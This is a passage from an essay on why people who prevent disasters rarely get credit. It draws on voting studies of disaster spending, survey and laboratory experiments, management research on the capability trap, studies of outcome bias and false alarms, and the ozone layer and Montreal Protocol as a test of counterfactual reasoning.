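The state still had hundreds of millions of surgical masks eight years after the ridicule, though many were old. The officials who let the stock run down had other reasons, including tight budgets after the financial crisis and a belief that Chinese factories could supply more masks quickly. They may also have remembered how Bachelot was treated, but officials don't usually record fear of ridicule as a reason. The United States also entered the pandemic with too few masks, without any comparable ridicule of a health minister, so France could easily have had a shortage even if Bachelot had not been mocked. The mockery probably made it harder to argue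 for spending on preparation, but nobody has shown that it caused the shortage.

People who reassessed Bachelot also conflated two decisions. Critics in 2010 had mainly attacked the vaccine order, while admirers in 2020 praised the masks, many of which earlier ministers had bought because they feared bird flu. She deserves credit for maintaining and publicly defending that stock. But a coronavirus pandemic ten years later is not evidence that France needed 94 million doses of flu vaccine in 2009. The better defence of that order is that Bachelot placed it when experts expected each person to need two doses and nobody yet knew how mild the pandemic would be.

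## Whether voters, managers and observers reward prevention

Cases like those of David Sencer and Roselyne Bachelot can't show whether prevention usually goes unrewarded, because nobody keeps a list of the officials who prepared for a threat and stayed in office. Political scientists, psychologists and management researchers have looked for more systematic evidence.

### American voters and disaster spending

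In the best-known test, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra collected the votes of nearly all 3,141 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county and election, they added up federal spending over the previous three years on relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes. They tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties where the spending had risen. Comparing each county with itself over time accounts for lasting differences between places, such as a coast that always gets more hurricanes.

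| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending a year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | Gain | None detected |
| Effect on later disaster damage | None detected | Reduction |

Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, which is roughly $27,000 a vote. Preparedness spending had a slightly negative estimated effect on the vote, but it was too small to distinguish from zero.

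A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 in that cycle. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so Healy and Malhotra added the later savings, assuming that the protection loses 6 per cent of its value each year and that the money could have earned 4 per cent a year elsewhere. This brought the total saving to about $15 for each dollar spent.

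The standard error of that estimate implies a plausible range from about $3 to about $27. The estimate is also an average for the projects that governments chose, and the ones they passed over may have been less worthwhile. Even a return of $3 for every dollar would justify spending more on preparedness, but between the 1988 and 2004 elections the government's preparedness spending fell from 28 cents to 5 cents for each dollar of relief, or to 1 cent without a firefighting programme aimed mostly at terrorism.

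Healy and Malhotra found that all of the gain in votes from disaster relief came from payments made directly to individuals. Relief that went to whole communities, for clearing debris for example, won no detectable votes. Voters seem to have rewarded money that reached them personally, which is a narrower conclusion than Healy and Malhotra's own, that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether a grant to strengthen someone's own roof would also have won votes.

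Healy and Malhotra ruled out some explanations for the missing reward. If voters failed to credit a president because projects took too long, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they did not. They also did not respond more to election-year spending or to especially large projects. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects. They also could not test whether voters had trouble imagining what a flood would have done without the new levee.

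One programme may have been an exception. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for preparations that involved local businesses and residents. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain this. President George W. Bush's administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Observers credited the programme with limiting the damage there.

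A disaster in one place can also make prevention popular in another. Experts had been warning about California's levees for some time, but voters there did not approve $4.1 billion for flood control until 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, with 64 per cent in favour. The effect may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern, but the questions differed, so the true decline was probably smaller.

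### Surveys in which people prefer prevention

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters wanted from how they voted. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after interest in Covid-19 had faded. In 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Respondents also wrote down their thoughts about disaster spending before seeing any mention of prevention or relief, and 30 per cent brought up prevention while 33 per cent brought up relief.

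The researchers then described a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on either prevention or relief, and compared this governor with one who had refused to do so. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

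Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that were solely about preparing for disasters. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects. Eleven is too few to show that prevention is more popular than other causes, but the result is hard to explain if voters don't care about prevention.

The surveys left out most of what makes prevention hard to reward. Respondents were told that disaster prevention is "when government spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works. They were also told exactly what the governor had done. Real voters have to find out what an official did and then judge whether it made any difference. The governor in the experiment was asking for support before a disaster, so the answers don't show how people would judge the same spending after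 ten years without a disaster.

Other surveys also find that people want prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite Bechtel and Mannino, who asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. The 2035 Initiative's summary of this research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that legislators typically believe voters care more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise a new levee, so voters are less likely to hear of it.

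People may like prevention in general and still not reward it, because they rarely know who paid for it. This would reconcile the surveys with the election results. People may find it easier to punish a lack of prevention. A severe flood struck one large American city shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents surveyed thought that government policies had made their neighbourhood either more or less prepared for flooding, and those views were linked to opposition to the mayor. The link might also run the other way, since people who already disliked the mayor would have been readier to blame the city for the flooding.

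### Why voters might distrust a politician who prepares

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers an explanation that doesn't assume voters are ignorant or short-sighted. In its mathematical model, fully rational voters know that their government spends too little on preventing disasters, but they re-elect it anyway and would punish a politician who spent more.

Politicians know their own motives, but voters don't. Some want to protect the public, while others want to spend money because they or their friends will profit. A flood wall looks much the same in either case, and years may pass before a flood shows whether anyone needed it. Relief is easier to check, because voters can see the wrecked houses and whether the money arrived. The size of a prevention budget therefore becomes a clue to the politician's motives.

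Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of politicians are honest, and that 20 per cent of the honest ones and 80 per cent of the dishonest ones would spend heavily on prevention. Out of 100 politicians, 14 honest and 24 dishonest ones would spend heavily, so a voter who sees heavy spending should put the chance that the politician is honest at 37 per cent. The chance is 70 per cent for an unknown challenger, so the voter is right to prefer the challenger, even if this flood wall was a good idea.

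Honest politicians can foresee that voters will suspect heavy spending on prevention, so they spend less than they think is right. Heavy spending then looks even more suspicious, because fewer honest politicians do it. To spend what they think is right without arousing suspicion, politicians must give voters other evidence of good faith, such as an independent audit.

The model fits the accusations against computer consultants after Y2K and against drug companies after the 2009 pandemic. In both cases the critics could see who had been paid but not what would have happened without the work.

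The model is harder to test against election results. It predicts that voters would punish heavy spending on prevention, while Healy and Malhotra found neither punishment nor reward. But if politicians expect to be punished, few will spend heavily, and the punishment will rarely show up in the data. The survey evidence is less favourable to the model. Gilens and colleagues gave people a list of reasons for putting relief first, and the risk of corruption was less persuasive than several others. Their hypothetical governor also gained support by spending more, though people may trust a hypothetical governor more than a real one whose relatives could profit from the spending.

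Laboratory games come closer to testing the claim about trust. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, describe a "disaster game" in which each member of a group receives real money and has a good chance of losing it to a simulated disaster. If the group pays enough into a common fund, the disaster doesn't happen and the players keep whatever they have left. In an early version from 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six, gave each student €40 and set each group a target of €120. Paying an equal share left each student with €20. When the chance of disaster was 90 per cent, members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep an average of €4 each, yet only five of ten groups reached the target.

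In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), Andrews, Delton and Kline added a leader who knew how much prevention would cost and could exaggerate that figure to the other players. When leaders stood to gain by exaggerating, players trusted them less and contributed less, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*. Gailmard and Patty's model depends on this kind of suspicion. Selfishness and confusion do not fully explain the players' behaviour, because in another version of the game, summarised by PoliSciData, they paid to protect other people from a disaster and even paid to find out how best to help.

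These experiments are good evidence that distrust reduces spending on prevention, but they measure what people pay beforehand, not whom they credit when the disaster doesn't happen.

### Why companies promote people who deal with emergencies

Voters see little of what officials do, but even managers, who work in the same building as the people they judge, make a similar mistake, according to *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001). The title comes from an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies in industries from oil to telecommunications, and built a model of why programmes to improve how a company works so often fail.

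In the model, output depends on how many hours people work and on capability, meaning how much each hour produces. Capability includes well-maintained machines, trained staff and sound procedures. It takes time to build and decays if people neglect it. When output falls below target, a company can slide into what Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap:

1. Managers press people to work harder. Overtime raises output at once.
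2. When people run out of hours, they skip maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises again, because a machine doesn't break down on the day someone misses its service.
3. Months later, neglected machines start to fail and output drops.
4. Managers see a new shortfall and press harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

When a manager puts time into improvement instead, output falls at first, because people stop production to service the machines, and rises only later. Anyone who judges the two managers after a month will therefore prefer the one who is letting the factory deteriorate.

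Managers also mistake skipped maintenance and training for extra effort. Suppose a factory presses each worker for six more hours' worth of output a week. Workers find two hours by cutting their breaks and take the other four from maintenance and training. The manager sees all six hours of extra output and concludes that the workers had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure on effort by a factor of three. When the machines fail later, the manager blames the workers again. Workers make this worse by hiding their shortcuts.

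Over time, this affects who gets promoted. In a company with frequent emergencies, the people who rescue late projects and restart broken production lines get noticed. They rise to senior positions and favour others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman, "Our culture rewards the heroes", and said this explained the leader's own career. The interviews make the pattern believable, but the researchers did not count promotions, so they can't say how much working in prevention reduces a person's chances of promotion.

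Two of the companies in their case studies escaped the trap. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it was spending 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the best firms in its industry, while its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. A team led by Winston Ledet, a manager, turned a model of the problem into a simulation resembling a board game, in which staff could experience several years of neglect or improvement in a few hours. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at plants that adopted the programme, while they rose by 7 per cent at 23 similar plants that did not.

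BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same methods in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. BP had announced that it would close the refinery, but another company bought it in 1998 and kept it open, which the local newspaper reported under the headline "Oil Refinery Rescued".

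The staff at Lima did get credit for prevention, partly because pumps fail often enough to count, an advantage few campaigners against nuclear war have had. Anyone could see that failures had fallen from 640 to 131 and judge roughly what the work had achieved. Even so, a member of the Du Pont team predicted that as soon as problems declined, the company would take people away and the problems would return. Cost-cutting did later weaken the programme there, so good records did not protect the company from the preparedness paradox.

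### Judging decisions by their results

In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments on outcome bias. In one, students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose doctor decided to operate. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to the man's life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Students rated the decision as better when they read that the man had survived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. Those whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 692 people and found a larger effect.

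Outcome bias often doesn't help people who prevent disasters, even though the outcome is good. Another of Baron and Hershey's results suggests why. Students who read about gambles rated a choice more highly if the option the gambler had rejected turned out badly. For someone who prevents a disaster, the rejected option was to do nothing, and nobody sees how that would have turned out. If observers assume that nothing would have happened anyway, they see only the downsides of acting. Sencer was unlucky in both respects, because observers saw paralysed patients and no epidemic.

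People also give credit to those who were merely lucky. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported an experiment in which students, NASA staff and contractors read about a manager who, under time pressure, had skipped an investigation into a possible flaw in a spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. People judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and much more favourably than the one who lost the spacecraft.

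Careful people compete with careless ones for jobs and budgets. If most risks don't cause an accident in any given year, a manager who ignores them will usually look as competent as one who deals with them, and will have spent less.

Near misses can also make people more careful, depending on how people interpret them. In later experiments about hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people who thought of an earlier storm as having done them no harm became less willing to protect themselves. Reminding people how close the damage had come made them more willing. The same incident can therefore support either side of an argument. People who campaigned for de-alerting saw the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as a nuclear war that almost happened, while defenders of the existing system saw it as a false alarm that the system caught.

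### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

If the fable of the boy who cried wolf is right, people who have heard a false alarm will take less notice of the next one. In laboratory experiments described in his 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelled it, and the next warning frightened them less. Fear in a laboratory is only a rough guide to how people behave in a storm, and the evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed.

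Much of the research concerns American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people than similar tornadoes elsewhere. Simmons and Sutter had no direct data on whether people ignored the warnings, so other differences between the areas might explain part of the effect.

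Surveys have given conflicting results on whether false alarms make residents less likely to take shelter after a tornado warning. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But the same people had little idea how common false alarms were in their county, so they can't have been consciously keeping track. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no sign that false alarms made people complacent. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter.

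False alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes, which give people more time to think. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed people on the coast of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 missed places that had been ordered to evacuate. Few residents gave the earlier false alarm as a reason for staying home the next time. They paid more attention to the storm's strength and path.

How a forecaster words a warning also affects how people respond to it. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide whether to treat roads with salt before a possible frost. More false alarms made the volunteers slightly less likely to follow advice, but telling them the probability of frost improved their decisions more than reducing the false alarms did. This gives some support to people like Graham Allison who put numbers on their warnings. However, the volunteers could check the forecasts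 against the weather many times, and nobody can do that with forecasts of nuclear terrorism.

The fable is therefore at most partly right about weather. False alarms probably reduce trust somewhat, but people often forgive them, especially if they understand why the forecaster was unsure. A tornado warning also has no effect on the tornado, and when a storm misses a town, everyone can see that it went elsewhere. Warnings about loose nukes or computer failures can lead people to prevent the disaster, so those who gave them could have been right and still appear to have raised a false alarm. None of these studies tested how the public treats a warning like that.

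### From frequent hazards to single catastrophes

In Good Authority, Malhotra drew on the findings about disaster spending to argue that the United States was so badly prepared for a pandemic because voters don't reward politicians for being ready. That is plausible, but the county data covered storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. In 95 per cent of cases, the county had suffered at least one damaging event in the three years before an election, and voters still failed to reward preparedness. They might reward it even less for a danger they have never seen, or more, because an unfamiliar danger frightens them. Spending on airport security after the attacks of September 2001 suggests that fear and visibility can produce plenty of prevention, perhaps too much.

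The election studies also concern people in office, and most of the nuclear-risk advocates never stood for election. Richard Lugar did, and he lost his seat for reasons that had little to do with securing Soviet weapons. Scientists like Thomas Neff and campaigners like Bruce Blair got credit from colleagues, foundations and journalists, who know more than the average voter about who did what. Hidden work should therefore be less of a problem, though these groups may still disagree about how likely the disaster was.

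The experiments have also been too short to show how credit for prevention changes over time. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied German voters after the government gave generous help to victims of the Elbe flood in 2002. The governing Social Democrats gained about seven percentage points in the flooded districts that year, and about a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election in 2005. Gratitude for a success that voters can't see might fade even faster. But the reputations of people who warned of a danger can improve with time, as Bachelot's did when a new emergency made her precautions look wise.

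Researchers could test more directly than they have whether people reward prevention. An experiment could describe an official who spent money to prevent a rare disaster that never came, and vary only what participants learn about the baseline risk. If participants gave the official more credit when the evidence showed that the danger had been real, better evidence would help people who deserve credit get it. Otherwise, even a well-documented success might go unrewarded.

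## How to test whether prevention worked, with the ozone layer as the example

Suppose a government pays for work to prevent a disaster, and the disaster does not happen. An observer with no earlier opinion considers three explanations equally likely: the risk was 5 per cent all along, the work cut it from 50 per cent to 5, or it stayed at 50 per cent despite the work.

The first two explanations each imply a 95 per cent chance of a quiet period, and the third implies a 50 per cent chance. The observer revises the starting probabilities by multiplying each one by the matching chance, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. The probability of the first explanation, for example, rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.50), or about 40 per cent.

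| Explanation | Chance of a quiet period | At the start | After one quiet period | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk always 5% | 95% | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| Risk cut from 50% to 5% | 95% | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| Risk 50%, work useless | 50% | 33% | 21% | 12% |

The absence of a disaster is evidence against the view that the risk was high and the work useless, but it can't show whether the risk was low or prevention succeeded. Graham Allison was right that one toss reveals little about a weighted coin, but more tosses would not help here, because even a hundred periods without a disaster would fit both explanations equally well.

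One quiet period gives some support to both sceptics and defenders. It lowers the chance that the danger was ever as high as 50 per cent from 67 per cent to 60, and raises the chance that the work reduced the danger from 33 per cent to 40.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have survived the disaster to record it. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* likens its argument about extinction to the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people can't observe catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing. Some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence about such a risk, which would leave each of the three explanations with a probability of one third. Others think survivors should treat their survival like any other evidence.

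### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Suppose an inspection finds something that is four times as likely if the risk began at 50 per cent as if it was always 5 per cent. After one quiet period and this discovery, there is a 14 per cent chance that the risk was always low, a 56 per cent chance that the work reduced it, and a 30 per cent chance that the risk was high and the work was useless. A low risk now looks unlikely, but useless work looks more likely than before, because evidence of a serious danger doesn't show that anybody reduced it. An investigator needs evidence about both the size of the danger and the effect of the work.

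When engineers find and fix a fault, they can show both that it was real and that the repair worked. For example, a machine might fail a year 2000 clock test and then pass it after the repair. The main weakness of such a test is that it doesn't show how much harm the fault would have done, since people might have noticed it and coped.

An intercepted attempt shows that somebody tried to cause harm and that a safeguard worked at least once. But nobody knows how many attempts went undetected, and the number of interceptions depends on how hard the police look. Undercover buyers can also create the trade they are looking for, as critics said of a German operation that drew smuggled plutonium to Munich in 1994.

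Near misses are more common than disasters, so investigators can count them. If one near miss in 100 led to a disaster, 20 near misses would imply a risk of roughly 18 per cent of at least one disaster. But nobody knows the actual rate. A near miss also shows that either a safeguard worked or people were lucky, and governments often keep such incidents secret.

Comparison with an untreated group works best when the treatment is assigned at random. In the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, about 57 of every 100,000 children who received a placebo developed paralytic polio, compared with 16 of every 100,000 who received the vaccine. Outside such trials, the groups usually differ in other ways, and protection can spread from one to the other, as it did to countries that spent little on the year 2000 problem. This kind of comparison is impossible when a danger threatens the whole planet,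 because there is no second group.

Scientists can sometimes use a physical model to calculate what would have happened without prevention. The main weakness of such a model is that it may leave out an important process that nobody has discovered yet. A model of the atmosphere also can't predict what governments and companies would have done as the damage grew.

Finally, forecasters can write down in advance what they expect with preventive action and without it, so that they can't adjust the forecasts afterwards to suit the result. Only one of the two conditions will come about, so the forecast for the other will remain untested. But if both forecasts come from the same model, the success of one is some reason to trust the other.

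### From the 1974 warning to the Montreal Protocol

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they don't burn and are hardly poisonous. They are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down.

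In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happened to them. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then destroy ozone in two steps:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second step and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland calculated that if industry kept releasing CFCs at the rate of the early 1970s, the world would eventually lose 7 to 13 per cent of its ozone. Their forecast depended on a clear condition, and other chemists could test the reactions behind it in a laboratory.

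The chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, called the theory "a science fiction tale". The head of a company that made valves for spray cans complained to Rowland's university, and for about a decade chemistry departments rarely invited Rowland to speak. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

The companies had some reason for doubt, because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone and the official estimates kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of about 16 per cent, but in 1984 it expected only 2 to 4 per cent. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but by the mid-1980s world production of CFCs was growing again as manufacturers found other uses for them.

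In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their research station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The models covered reactions between gases, but the Antarctic losses depended on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which form only in extreme cold. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemicals but had not foreseen where the worst damage would occur or how quickly.

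Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs and similar chemicals, on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments into the hole announced that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose sharply. This was strong evidence against rival theories that the sun or the wind had caused the hole.

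The first version of the treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have stopped chlorine from accumulating. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required them to end production by 1996, and poorer countries followed by 2010. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. By then the evidence was much stronger, but the company also had a commercial motive, since it was developing substitutes to sell once a ban took effect.

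### Simulations of a world without the treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 per cent a year. Their model combined the chemistry of the atmosphere with its temperatures and winds. In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980.

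In the tropical lower stratosphere, ozone stayed constant until about 2053 and then collapsed to almost nothing by 2058. As more air rose in the tropics, the stratosphere there cooled enough for the same kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Newman and colleagues found that by 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

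Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and the world average is about 300. Losing two-thirds would leave about 100. The lowest reading at the South Pole in 2026 was 105 (NOAA, 2026). In the simulation, average ozone across the whole planet would therefore have been about as low as the South Pole's yearly minimum is now.

These results depend heavily on the assumed growth. At 3 per cent a year, production in 2065 would be ten times the 1987 level, while at 1 per cent it would be about twice. All-geo's blog review *It's official* points out that the model also omitted sea-surface warming from the extra CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and the full chemical effects of more ultraviolet light in the lower atmosphere.

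Other researchers have tested the result in two ways. In 2012 Rolando Garcia and colleagues used a different model with similar growth in CFCs and also found that ozone would have collapsed in the middle of the century. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues studied a much shorter period and estimated that, without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013 and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. Their result is less dramatic but more reliable, because it requires far fewer assumptions about what industry would have done.

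Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, also counted the damage that ultraviolet light would have done to plants, which would then have absorbed less carbon dioxide. According to UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*, the researchers assumed that CFC use would have kept rising by 3 per cent a year. They estimate that without the Montreal Protocol, the air would have contained an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide by the end of this century, enough to warm the world by another 0.5 to 1.0°C.

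With the direct warming from the CFCs, the total would have been about 2.5°C, according to Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*. Young told the magazine Eos that by about 2100, plants in the simulation were taking up only 15 per cent as much carbon as in the world with the treaty. This estimate is less certain than the estimate of ozone loss, because it also depends on an assumption about how plants would respond to radiation much stronger than most experiments have used.

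Both simulations show what CFCs would have done if people had kept making more of them every year, even as sunburn became quicker and crops began to fail. They don't show what would have happened without the treaty, because governments would probably have acted at some point. Young acknowledged this, saying that "we can hope that we never would have reached the catastrophic world" in the simulation, as quoted in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*.

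The treaty's contribution is therefore the difference between acting in 1987 and acting later, perhaps much later. That difference could still be very large, since some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, so a late ban would have left people living with the damage for generations.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The last full official assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continued. The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency that co-sponsors the assessments, reports these dates in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Since about 2000, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole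 appeared. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributed the size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica that traps cold air.

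Scientists measure the ozone-depleting chemicals as well as the hole, because a single year's hole can make the problem look nearly over, as in 2025, or make the treaty look like a failure, as in 2026. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting chemical as it did in 2000. This is also a counterfactual, but a modest one, because scientists have seen how the atmosphere behaves with that much chlorine.

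The forecasts for a world with the treaty have been right about the direction but too optimistic about the speed. The official 2006 assessment projected that a standard measure of ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere would fall to its pre-1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 the projected date had moved to 2066, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Part of the change came from better estimates of how long the chemicals last, and part from unexpected emissions.

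Some of those emissions are legal. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (ingredients for other chemicals) because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues found in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) that the leaks are larger. According to MIT, ozone would recover by 2066 at the assumed leak rate, but not until about 2073 at the current one.

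Some emissions were illegal. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. But the UN's Ozone Secretariat reported that at their meeting in November 2026 they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few. Without enough stations, a future violation could go unnoticed for longer.

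### Why the scientists received credit

In October 1995 Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had shown in 1970 how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. The committee credited them with contributing to "our salvation" from a global environmental problem. The Antarctic hole was still severe and recovery had not begun, so the committee could honour chemistry that other scientists had already confirmed without having to decide why a disaster hadn't happened.

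Some people still doubted the danger. Three weeks before the prize, a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on whether scientists had exaggerated it. Tom DeLay, a Republican leader who wanted to repeal the American ban on CFCs, mocked the award as the "Nobel Appeasement Prize". Some popular books argued that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs did. But rain washes most volcanic chlorine out before it reaches the stratosphere. Satellites also found fluorine compounds there in amounts that matched CFCs and could not have come from volcanoes.

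The sceptics had one good example of a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over northern countries that spring, and Senator Al Gore spoke of one over President Bush's holiday home in Maine. The Arctic stratosphere warmed and no such hole appeared. The forecast depended on one season's weather, so its failure doesn't count against the chemistry or the treaty.

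A more recent version of the scare argument clearly illustrates the preparedness paradox. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh asked on Twitter why people had panicked about the ozone layer and then stopped talking about it. Many people replied, explaining that governments had banned the chemicals.

The ozone scientists received far more credit than the people who fixed the Y2K bug, mostly because some of the predicted harm occurred. The hole was large and visible on satellite maps, and scientists could show that chlorine from CFCs had caused it. Rowland and Molina had also published their warning 11 years before Farman's team announced the hole. By the time the treaty took full effect, the manufacturers, who had been the scientists' most powerful critics, had substitutes to sell and no longer had much reason to attack them.

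Late action may have helped Rowland and Molina's reputations. If governments had banned CFCs everywhere in 1975, the ozone hole might have stayed too small to attract attention. Their work would have prevented more damage, but many people might have remembered them as the chemists who got spray cans banned because of a theory.

Richard Stolarski, who helped write the 2009 simulation study, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well. He was also one of the first scientists to study how chlorine destroys ozone, so the study partly assesses a danger he helped reveal. This is a small objection to the study, because researchers elsewhere have reproduced its main result.

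### Dividing credit between two safeguards

Good evidence that prevention worked may still not show who deserves the credit. Suppose either of two safeguards alone would cut a risk from 50 per cent to 5, and having both cuts it no further. With both in place, removing one changes nothing, so each safeguard's contribution is zero by the usual counterfactual test, even though removing both would raise the risk by 45 percentage points.

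In 1995, the philosopher Michael McDermott described a version of this puzzle in which someone catches a cricket ball flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people first say that the catch did not save the window, because the wall would have stopped the ball anyway. McDermott then points out that the catcher and the wall together kept the ball from the window, and asks which of them did it. Most people now choose the catcher, since the ball never reached the wall.

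In 2000 another philosopher, John Collins, replaced the wall with a second fielder who would have caught the ball if the first had missed it. People are then more willing to say that the first fielder saved the window, although it would have survived in either case. Collins explains the difference by arguing that a fielder might easily have dropped the ball, while the wall failing to stop it is far-fetched. People give less credit to whoever acted first when the backup is more reliable.

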